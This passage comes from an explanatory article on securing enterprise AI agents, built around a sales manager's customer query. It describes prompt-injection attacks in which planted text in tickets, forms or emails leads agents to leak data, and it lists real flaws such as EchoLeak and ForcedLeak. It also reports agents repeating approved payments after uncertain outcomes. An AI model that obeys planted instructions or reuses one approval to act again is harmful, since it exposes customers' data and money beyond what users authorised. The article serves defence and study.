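Shavit then let the agent read the user's own emails, calendar, files, chats, and travel and banking data without any check. The reason given is that a read caused by planted text does no harm unless the agent then changes or sends something, and the audit still checks those steps. This table shows the effect of the change, counting an attack as successful only if it got past the audit at a harmful step:

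| What the audit checks | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks blocked, all calls checked | Harmless tasks blocked, own-data reads unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Leaving these reads unchecked did not change the attack rates in the table. Checking the order of steps stopped a few more attacks but blocked many more harmless tasks. Shavit also used a second model to review flagged calls, without showing it any tool results. Each review took about 3.6 seconds. When tools and arguments were checked but reads were not, the review lowered the share of harmless tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the reviewer allowed none of the 226 flagged harmful calls.

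Shavit obtained these figures by replaying old records of GPT-4o, and assumed that the agent wouldn't find another way around a blocked call. In a small live test of 20 runs, GPT-5.2 never followed the planted text, even with no defence, so there was nothing for the audit to prevent. The results are better evidence of how the checks compare than of how much they would protect a current agent.

The argument for leaving reads unchecked also doesn't apply to Ana's agent. In AgentDojo, the data belongs to the user, who loses nothing when the agent reads it back to them, but Ana's agent searches records about customers and colleagues. If it opens Daniel's sick leave record and tells Ana, it has already harmed Daniel, even though it changed no data and sent nothing to anyone else.

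Shavit acknowledges that an attack that leaks data through reads alone would evade the audit. The paper also measures how often an attack's first malicious call gets through, even if that call only reads data. By that measure, the attack success rate rose from 3.3% under the full audit to 11.4% when reads were left unchecked. The lower rate measured at the harmful step may be the right one for a personal assistant, but for a company agent, the reads that account for the difference could themselves be a data breach.

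Shi and colleagues also allowed common read-only tools throughout their AgentDojo test, so Progent's 1.0% has the same limitation. Ana's company could safely leave a few reads unchecked, such as those of her own calendar, but exempting all read-only tools would be too broad.

### What people approve

When the rules don't determine whether to allow a call, the agent can ask a person. Zhu and colleagues describe four patterns in existing products: approval for every call, approval for risky calls only, approval once when the user connects a service, and no approval. They simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, someone who asked 20 questions a day would see roughly four to 12 approval requests.

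People may turn off approval if it interrupts them too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. These reports don't show how common automatic approval is among all users, but they show why a company can't count on someone reading each request.

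In August 2026, Yan tested three kinds of approval on 113 people who didn't work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group reviewed every action. For another, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

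| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. They approved 65% of the requests to read their bank transactions and 74% of those to read their private messages. In the group asked to approve every action, both figures were 35%.

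Part of that gap is misleading, because ten of the 35 people who set rules had chosen "never" for private information and weren't asked. Counting everyone in the group, including two who had chosen "allow", the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35, or 54%, still well above 35%. The difference from the group with model review was less certain. Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment.

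In the study, the people who saw the most requests also blocked the most unwanted actions, which doesn't support the simplest account of approval fatigue. But a session lasted about 11 minutes, and habits may take weeks to form. The more worrying result for a company is that even people with only 18 decisions to make, each plainly described, approved about two in five actions they hadn't asked for.

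Better approval prompts may help. PAuth's question about paying $301 to Citi is far more informative than a request for permission to make transfers. For Ana, a useful prompt would show how many accounts the agent would read, which fields, and whose data they contain. Ordinary code should generate the prompt from the actual call, because a misled model could describe the call misleadingly.

Software can also prompt people less often by predicting their answers. Yan describes a system by Wu and colleagues that learns from people's past choices about access to their data, and another, Janus, that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests of Janus with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not suit a later one. In Yan's own study, people's stated preferences matched what happened to the same actions minutes later only about three-quarters of the time. Zhu and colleagues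 also suggest using predictions to reduce prompts, but consider current predictive models unreliable.

A narrower approach is to reuse an approval only for calls within set limits on the tool and its arguments, as a system called ConLeash does. Without such limits, an agent could reuse one approval for different things. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study in which 16 people tried ConLeash and stated a limit in their own words for it to enforce.

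Even perfect predictions of Ana's choices would show only whether she would open Daniel's sick leave record, not whether he would want her to. Her approval is enough to settle what she meant by a question, but the personnel department should decide whether she can see someone else's personnel record. The department can review the reason and isn't waiting for an answer about customers.

### A rule for Ana's question

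The company could combine these approaches. Administrators write the limits on accounts and fields once. When Ana asks her question, a model chooses from the permissions they have prepared, before it reads any records. The result could look like this:

```
Valid for: the signed-in user, until the agent answers this question

ALLOW read customers
  rows:   accounts_of(user)
  fields: account_id, name, renewal_date, contact_id

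ALLOW read usage
  rows:   accounts_of(user), last 90 days
  fields: account_id, week, active_users

ALLOW read support_tickets
  rows:   accounts_of(user), last 90 days
  fields: account_id, date, status, text

ALLOW read staff_directory
  rows:   contact_ids returned by "read customers"
  fields: name, job_title, work_email

DENY everything else
```

For Ana, `accounts_of(user)` returns her 120 accounts, whatever region the model puts in the call. The rule doesn't cover discounts, calendars or personnel records, and it expires with the question, so permissions don't build up.

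Ana wouldn't have to approve any of these calls. The agent would tell her once that it is about to check the last 90 days of usage and complaints for the 120 accounts she manages, and she could correct it if she meant something else. If it later needed a full year of usage figures, Ana could approve that herself, because the data would still concern only her accounts. If it requested personnel records, the enforcement point would refuse, and Ana would not have the option to approve the request.

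The rule would probably block some useful calls at first, such as one to look up unpaid invoices. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of a least-privilege system should measure wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks it stops. The company could review the refusals each month and add invoices to the prepared permissions if managers often needed them.

The agent would still read customers' ticket text. An instruction planted in a ticket couldn't make the agent open Ben's accounts or send an email, because the rule allows neither. It could still make the agent leave an unhappy customer off Ana's list, because the rule controls the agent's calls but not the content of its answer.

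## Instructions hidden in the data, and limits on where data may go

A customer could direct Ana's agent by planting an instruction in a support ticket, an attack called prompt injection. Ana would probably never see the instruction, because she asked for a list and not for the tickets.

The model may obey the sentence because it receives Ana's question, the tool descriptions and the ticket as one long sequence of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database treats text from a web form as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to keep commands separate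 from other text inside a language model.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into doing something its maker forbade. A company that trusts its staff may not worry much about jailbreaking, but it is still exposed to prompt injection. Even if Ana asks an honest question, the agent could follow an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket.

### Why each new connection adds risk

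Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the text that lead it to send them private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, though planted text can still mislead an agent that reads it.

Ana's agent already has the first two, because it reads the customer database and the support tickets. Suppose the company now adds a web search tool to look for news of layoffs, which may mean a customer is about to cancel. The search terms go to an outside company, so the tool gives data a way out. A reviewer who looked only at the search tool might see nothing wrong with it, and the company approved the other two sources months ago. The danger comes from combining all three, so the company has to review the whole set each time it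 adds a tool.

MCP makes such combinations easy because it lets users connect tools from many sources. A single email tool can supply all three ingredients, since it can let an agent read strangers' messages, access private ones and send new ones.

Data can also leak in ways that are easy to overlook. Willison points out that a program can send data out by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. An agent with no tool for sending data could therefore still leak it through its answer if the chat window loads images from outside addresses.

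### Flaws found in real products

Researchers have demonstrated this problem in several widely used products. The table shows where each flaw's three ingredients came from.

| Flaw | Outsider's text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | An email | Whatever Copilot had retrieved for the user | A web address in the answer |
| GitHub's MCP server, 2025 | A public report about a software project | Private code | A proposed code change |
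| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | An enquiry form on a company's website | Customer database | A web address |
| CVE-2026-21520, Microsoft Copilot Studio | A SharePoint form | Customer data | An email |
| Second Agentforce flaw, 2026 | An enquiry form | Sales enquiries in the customer database | An email |

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, could have let an attacker take company data without the user doing anything in particular. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* found that the attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft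 knew of no real attacks and that customers didn't need to take any action.

The GitHub case shows that connecting an agent to a single server can supply all three ingredients. Willison describes an MCP server that could read public reports filed by anyone, open private code, and publish a proposed change containing what it had found.

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents. Some companies add sales enquiries from a website form to their Salesforce database, which puts text written by outsiders among their own records. Noma Labs, which found the flaw, said that outsiders might have been able to take sensitive customer data. Salesforce Ben reports Noma's view that companies whose agents regularly processed these enquiries might have been affected, and that the immediate risk was over.

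According to Nudge Security's timeline, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and on 8 September Salesforce began restricting the web addresses its agents could use. Salesforce also had to secure an expired web domain that was still on its list of trusted addresses. In a statement to Infosecurity Magazine (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*), Salesforce said its patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses.

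That fix dealt with web addresses, but the second Agentforce flaw used email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that text in a public enquiry form could make an agent email out sales records. The same article covers CVE-2026-21520, a flaw that could let a SharePoint form trigger an agent's connected actions and send customer data to an outsider. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists that flaw as fixed and not exploited. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, credits Capsule Security with finding both flaws and reports that both companies issued patches.

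Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves, as Salesforce did in 2025. They can instead filter incoming text. In an earlier Copilot Studio case, the researchers who found the flaw wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance that Microsoft's fix seemed to consist mainly of a classifier that blocked their malicious text. Unlike filtering, blocking a route doesn't depend on recognizing every new wording of an attack. But the second Agentforce flaw shows that a company has to find and block every route.

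Planted text can also arrive in the user's own request. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed a flaw that researchers called SearchLeak. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that clicking a malicious link to Copilot could have exposed emails, files and login codes, because Copilot worked with the user's permissions. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

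### What a low success rate protects

AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and Shavit used, simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. The version Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. Researchers pair each task with every attack in the same setting, then count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it does what the attacker wanted.

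In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average attack success rate of 39.14% against an agent with no defences. The rate ranged from 10.42% in the travel setting to 84.13% in the Slack setting, so a company can't assume that the average applies to its own agent.

GPT-5.2 never followed the planted text in Shavit's 20 live runs, so newer models may be much harder to mislead. But even if attacks worked 14% of the time, about 5% of 20-run tests would have no successful attacks.

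Even an accurate low rate applies to a single attempt, and a customer can send many tickets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who sends 20 tickets has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, which is why Willison calls 95% a failing grade in security. If the filter stops 99.9%, an attacker who sends 500 tickets still has a 39% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Sending the same failed sentence 500 times may achieve nothing, but an attacker who changes the wording after each failure could do better than these figures.

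A defence that does well on one test can also fail when planted text arrives by another route. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's tools separate. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 0.82% of attacks succeeded. On another benchmark, when the planted text came from a document store that fed IsolateGPT's planning model, 43% to 55% succeeded.

A low attack success rate is still useful because it means that most careless or widely copied attacks fail, which leaves fewer incidents to investigate. But it doesn't measure how much data a successful attack would expose. An agent that resists 99.9% of attacks but can send out all 40,000 customer records may be a greater risk than one that resists 95% but cannot send any data out.

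These rates also omit some attacks that would matter to Ana. Costa and colleagues didn't count an attack as a real success if it changed only the text of an answer and not the agent's actions, and exposed no confidential data. By that standard, it wouldn't count if a customer got the agent to leave them off Ana's list.

### Labelling the ticket and the customer record

Information-flow control assumes that the model will sometimes obey planted text, and limits what can happen next. Its labels can list permitted readers, as described earlier, and can also record whether data came from a trusted source. The idea dates from the 1970s. In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which applies it to agents.

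Suppose Ana's agent reads a support ticket and the customer record of the company that sent it. Daniel looks after the account, Eva works in support, and Ben may see the record because the customer also has an office in his region. The labels could look like this:

```
ticket:   untrusted, readers = {Ana, Daniel, Eva}
record:   trusted,   readers = {Ana, Daniel, Ben}
summary:  untrusted, readers = {Ana, Daniel}
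```

1. **Label on reading.** The code around each tool adds the label as the data arrives. The ticket is untrusted because an outsider wrote it. The record is trusted because, in this example, only staff can edit it.
2. **Spread the labels.** When the model writes a summary from both, nobody can be sure which source influenced which word. The code therefore marks the summary as untrusted and allows only people who may read both sources to see it.
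3. **Check before acting.** The enforcement point compares the labels with the rules for the next call. It also considers whether untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make that call.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out two rules for the third step. The agent may change something only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. It may send data if the same is true, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. After the model has read the ticket, the rules would work like this:

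| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the summary to Daniel | Allow | He may read both sources |
| Email the summary to Eva | Block | She may not read the customer record |
| Email the summary to an outsider | Block | The outsider may read neither source |
| Change the customer's renewal date | Block | The ticket may have prompted the change |

The planted sentence could still persuade the model to try any of these actions, but it couldn't change the labels or the rules.

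The rule for sending has an exception. If Ana asks the agent to email Eva the customer's renewal date, and the model prepares the email before it reads any untrusted text, the call is allowed because the decision came from Ana. This is convenient when Ana has the right to share the date. For salaries, the company could require both that the decision be trusted and that every recipient have permission to read the data.

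The rules also have to cover less obvious ways of sending data. The enforcement point should treat a web search like an email to the company that runs the search engine. FIDES normally treats an answer to the user as harmless, but Costa and colleagues note that developers can check answers too. EchoLeak shows why they should do so when the chat window can load outside content.

### What labels can miss

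The method depends on correct labels. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an AgentDojo case where text labelled as the user's own contained a possible injection, so their system did not track it. They describe this as a limitation of every information-flow system.

An administrator at Ana's company could easily make this mistake by labelling the whole customer database as trusted because it belongs to the company. But if a website form adds enquiries to that database, or an employee pastes a customer's email into the notes, some fields contain text written by outsiders. FIDES lets developers label each field separately, so they could mark the account number as trusted and the notes as untrusted.

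Labels also have to last as long as the data. If Ana's agent saves a summary of the ticket on Monday and reads it on Friday, the planted sentence may still be in the summary. *SPA* calls this a cross-query problem and keeps the labels on saved results, so the same limits apply on Friday.

Even with correct labels, the agent's actions may reveal confidential information. Suppose it searches the web for news only about customers who are likely to leave. Each search might contain only a public company name, but the search engine's operator could work out which customers are at risk. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Preventing it completely would mean blocking almost every outside call after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Searching for all 120 customers would hide which ones are at risk, but it would reveal Ana's customer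 list.

### When almost everything becomes restricted

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until the agent can do very little, a problem Zhong and colleagues call by its established name, "label creep". Once the model has read one ticket, that ticket is part of the input to every later step, so the simplest system treats all of those steps as untrusted. If Ana had asked the agent to find her unhappy customers and add a reminder to her calendar for each, it could find them but not add the reminders.

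The list of people allowed to read the data also shrinks with each added source. Once the agent combines the tickets, contracts and usage figures, Ana may be the only person allowed to see the result, even if Daniel has permission to see the part he needs.

Costa and colleagues measured how these defenses affect task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. This table compares an ordinary agent, the same agent with labels and checks, and FIDES. The last column counts attacks that the researchers judged to be real successes, and the other columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

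| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings with equal weight, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks, the one with simple labels 42%, and FIDES 50%. The objection is therefore well founded. FIDES completed more tasks than the agent with simple labels, but still far fewer than the agent with no protection.

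#### Hiding the text from the planning model

FIDES reduces label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's calls. When a ticket arrives, ordinary code stores its text and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as "ticket_1". The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text. The model's later decisions stay trusted because the customer's text could not have influenced them.

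If the agent needs to know what a ticket says, it can send the text to a second model that has no tools. The company can limit that model to a fixed set of replies, such as "complaint", "cancellation" or "neither". A planted sentence might make the model choose the wrong reply, but couldn't make it pass on an order to send out a contract. The company can then decide that such a limited reply is safe for the planning model to read. Costa and colleagues proposed these limited replies but didn't test the strict format, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

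This approach works best when the agent can plan its calls before it reads the data. In AgentDojo, the right calls depended on the data in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocked most of these tasks, because an attacker would want the agent to follow instructions in a file.

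Other failures came from the model, which sometimes confused the names of hidden items or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. The lost work in the table is therefore partly due to the older model, and current models might lose less.

CaMeL, another 2025 system, separates the two models more strictly. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planning model open a hidden item and accept tighter limits afterwards. CaMeL's approach protects the order of the calls, but planted text can still affect their arguments. In a test by Ji and colleagues in a simulated smart home, the owner asked an agent to give front-door access to a relative, using an ID from a message. Text planted in the message changed the ID, so CaMeL followed the right plan but gave access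 to the wrong person.

Requiring a trusted source for the ID would have blocked that call, but also the owner's legitimate request, because the real ID was in the message too. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for an email while allowing untrusted text in the body. Under such a rule, Ana's agent could take Daniel's address from the staff directory but not from a ticket.

#### Deciding which data mattered

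RTBAS, built by Zhong and colleagues, is designed to keep labels from spreading from data that is irrelevant to the next step. Before each call, a screener selects the parts of the conversation the agent needs. One version of the screener is a second language model. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the text influences the model's output. RTBAS then hides any data that is more restricted than the selected parts.

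Because of that second step, a mistake by the screener shouldn't weaken the protection. If the screener wrongly leaves out a ticket that Ana's agent needs, the agent may give a worse answer, but the ticket can't influence the call because the agent can't read it. If the screener wrongly selects a ticket, Ana may have to approve a harmless call.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules. When there was no attack, it lowered task completion by 10% with the language model as screener and by 7.4% with attention scores. The effect varied widely between settings. RTBAS did slightly better than an agent with no defence in office and travel tasks, but it completed only 22% or 33% of Slack tasks, depending on the screener. Many of the Slack tasks involved reading an untrusted website and then acting on it. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks unsafe without a person's approval,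 but their test skipped any call that needed approval, so RTBAS could have completed some of these tasks with an attentive user.

They also wrote 37 tests about private data in shopping, payments and flight booking. An agent that asked for approval before every call asked unnecessarily in 11 of the tests. RTBAS with a language model as screener asked unnecessarily in three, but failed to ask in four where a person had judged that it should.

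#### Labelling the tools

SEAgent, a system Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, labels tools and data stores. For example, one label records whether a tool returns unfiltered outside text, and another records how much harm the tool could do. It builds a graph of everything the agent has read and called, then checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside text to a tool that can make a fairly serious change.

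SEAgent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank, so those results aren't directly comparable with the ones for FIDES or RTBAS. SEAgent chose the right calls slightly more often than an unprotected agent in tasks with one tool or with at least three, but less often in tasks with two (71% against 79%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. With its memory system added, SEAgent averaged 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent.

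Tool labels take less work to set up than labels on every field, but they are less precise. Another of SEAgent's rules blocks any email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. At Ana's company, that rule could block an email to Daniel about his own customer as well as an email to a stranger. Unlike Cedar, SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, so a new kind of leak gets through until somebody writes a rule for it.

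#### Asking a person to vouch for the data

Kolluri and colleagues answer the objection by questioning how researchers measure the effect of information-flow systems on task completion. Agents with these systems have completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents. But in those comparisons, the protected agent had to stop whenever a call broke a rule, while the undefended one could do anything without approval. Many real products ask the user before they change or send anything, so Kolluri and colleagues count how many tasks an agent completes with no more than k approvals, and how many approvals it needs in total.

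By this measure, labels save work, because the agent has to ask for approval only for calls that the rules can't clear. On AgentDojo, a basic information-flow system cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the model information about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. For example, the model might finish every step that requires trusted data before it opens a ticket. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were allowed, and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

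Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each call that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once rather than answer ten requests. The system then treats the email as trusted.

This is convenient, but if the user overlooks a planted sentence in the email, the agent may act on it without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals in tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would say yes, so their results don't show how well people spot planted text. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action still approved about 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. Ana's task would be harder, because she would have to find a suspicious sentence in a long complaint rather than judge one plainly described action.

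Ana's original question doesn't require her to vouch for anything. The agent can plan all its calls in advance, keep the ticket text hidden, and have a second model mark each ticket as a complaint, a cancellation or neither. The answer goes only to Ana, who is allowed to read every source. A customer could still trick the second model into marking an angry ticket as "neither", so the agent should show how it marked each customer's tickets and link to the originals. If Ana then wants to reply to a customer or change a contract, she can start a new request in her own words.

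## Chains of agents and the record of who asked for what

So far, Ana's agent has made every call itself. In a large company, each department may instead build an agent for its own data. Suppose the support department runs a ticket agent, and Ana's sales agent asks it which of her customers have complained in the last 90 days. The ticket agent searches the tickets and returns a list.

The handover should carry Ana's identity, so that the ticket system can apply her permissions. It should also pass on no more authority than the sales agent holds. If Aᵢ is the set of calls that agent i may make, then every handover should satisfy

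Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ.

The sales agent is allowed to read contracts, usage figures and tickets for Ana's 120 accounts. The ticket agent needs access only to the tickets for those accounts, and only for a few minutes.

If the ticket agent uses its own service account instead, it becomes another confused deputy. It can read the tickets of all 40,000 customers, and it chooses which to return based only on the sales agent's message. If that message includes one of Ben's accounts by mistake, the ticket agent returns that account's complaints too. An instruction planted in one ticket could make it search every other customer's tickets. The ticket system would log each search under the ticket agent's name, and withdrawing Ana's access wouldn't stop the searches.

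Forwarding the sales agent's whole credential would preserve Ana's name but also give the ticket agent access to her contracts and usage figures. *Delegation Without Trust* compares a forwarded credential with a narrowed one in 2,000 random scenarios, in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked second agent could carry out all 8,100 with the full credential, but an average of only 1.5 with authority narrowed to its task. The result follows largely from the design, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. But the comparison shows that without narrowing, the possible damage grows with every system a company connects, so narrowing matters more in a large company.

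The same researchers found no built-in narrowing in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents. Developers have to add it themselves or use an outside control such as SEAgent, which blocked a confused-deputy attack involving several agents.

### What a chain of agents requires

Tallam calls the general problem authorization propagation: keeping access rules intact while agents fetch data, pass on tasks and combine results. It would remain even if nobody could ever mislead a model with planted text. Tallam's May 2026 paper sets out seven requirements:

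1. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions.
2. Each handover is explicit, limited and recorded.
3. The system checks authorization every time an agent reads data.
4. The company can restrict which data an agent may combine for a given user.
5. One record holds the authorization history of the whole task.
6. The company decides when checks happen, and doesn't just accept the software's default.
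7. If a read turns out to be unauthorized, the company can find every result that depended on it.

The usual access models meet only some of these requirements. Roles can't express a rule such as "the ticket agent may read these tickets only for Ana and only during this task". Attribute-based rules can, but they are checked separately for each read. Relationship-based systems such as Zanzibar come closest, though they usually describe people and treat delegation as a lasting relationship. Newer systems such as PAuth also meet some of the requirements, but Tallam found none that meets them all.

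The paper's evidence comes from three faults in one commercial AI platform. In one, the software failed to connect a user's session to a workspace, so it fell back to a login that covered the whole platform. In another, it reported that it had connected a workspace when it hadn't. In the third, add-on agents could present valid credentials although nobody had verified the software they ran on. None involved an attacker, and engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail when the connection failed. Tallam, who works for Kamiwaza AI, says three cases don't prove the theory. The first two also concern a user's session, not a handover between agents, so they support refusing access after an error more than they support the full list.

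Existing technical standards have gaps too. This table draws mainly on the comparison in *Delegation Without Trust*:

| Standard or method | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | A record of the agents acting for Ana | A guarantee that each handover narrows access |
| SPIFFE | An identity for each program, with keys that renew automatically | Limits on what one agent passes to another |
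| DPoP and mutual TLS | Tokens that are useless without the holder's private key | Any record of handovers |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen | Automatic renewal of keys |
| MCP authorization | Tokens that work at only one server | Narrowing at each handover |

A company can combine these, but no standard yet sets out how to do so for a chain of agents. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found no production-ready standard that lets every server in a chain trace a request back to the person who made it.

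### Tokens that record the chain

Token exchange already lets a token list the agents that have acted for Ana. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain doesn't narrow authority along it. The token shows the ticket server that the request came through the sales agent, but not what limits the sales agent set.

Several proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, try to fill this gap. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a record to the token at each handover. The record names both agents and gives the time and the permitted access. The authorization server signs the record, and the agent passing on the task can sign it too, which makes it harder for either to deny the handover later. The server can also pause to ask Ana for approval, for example when her agent first delegates to an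 unfamiliar agent.

Each handover record adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so five handovers can add 5 KB. Many web systems limit the part of a request that carries the token to 8 KB. The draft therefore recommends a maximum of five handovers and allows a token to link to the chain instead of containing it.

Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, proposes tokens that a server can check without contacting the authorization server. A simplified pair for Ana's question could look like this:

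```
SALES AGENT'S TOKEN
  user:     ana
  may read: customers, usage, tickets
  limits:   sales_manager = ana, max_rows = 500
  expires:  10:15

TICKET AGENT'S TOKEN
  user:     ana
  parent:   fingerprint of the sales agent's token
  may read: tickets
  limits:   sales_manager = ana, max_rows = 200
  expires:  10:05
```

The ticket server receives both tokens and checks their signatures. It then uses the fingerprint to confirm that the ticket agent's token came from this parent and not from a broader one. Next, it compares every limit in the two tokens. It would refuse the request if the ticket agent's token allowed 1,000 rows or expired at 10:30. It would also refuse a token with no row limit, because that would mean unlimited rows.

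Both drafts forbid an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but they allow it to pass on all of it. A sales agent that copied all its permissions into the ticket agent's token would pass every check. Someone still has to work out which permissions the ticket agent needs, which is the same problem as writing rules for Ana's question. The sales agent's token also stays valid after the handover, so anyone who stole both the token and its key could use it.

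The chain may also reveal too much to outsiders. If the ticket agent belonged to another company, that company could learn Ana's identity and which agents her employer uses. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six versions of a chain, some of which disclose only part of it.

These three drafts are individual proposals, not standards. An IETF working group adopted a broader draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and had replaced it with its own version by September. Kasselman and colleagues' draft combines existing standards and doesn't define a new kind of token. One of its methods is to exchange an access token for a short-lived transaction token tied to one operation and its details, so that nobody could reuse a token for a 100-euro payment to pay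 1,000 euros.

### One approval, several executions

Suppose Ana asks her agent to give an unhappy customer a 500-euro credit. She approves it, the authorization server issues a single-use token, and the billing system adds the credit, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the credit went through, so it uses Ana's approval again to get a second single-use token and adds another 500 euros.

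Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat a request in this way. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain. Across 10,152 runs, the agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. A system that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a new token for every repeat.

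Every run had an uncertain outcome, so the figures don't show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary work. Retrying isn't always a mistake, because sometimes the first attempt did fail, so the system around the agent has to make retrying safe.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, stores the approval in a database outside the prompt, along with the exact action and the number of times the agent may carry it out:

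1. When Ana approves the credit, CapLease creates a record that allows one use. If the agent asks again, CapLease finds the same record and doesn't create another.
2. Just before the call, CapLease marks that use as taken. If two copies of the agent try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. CapLease sends the call to the billing system with a fixed key. The billing system returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the action as finished.

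If the agent crashes before the receipt arrives, it retries with the same key. A billing system that supports such keys recognizes the repeat and returns the earlier result. If the billing system doesn't support them, CapLease can still prevent a new approval, but it can't guarantee that the customer gets only one credit.

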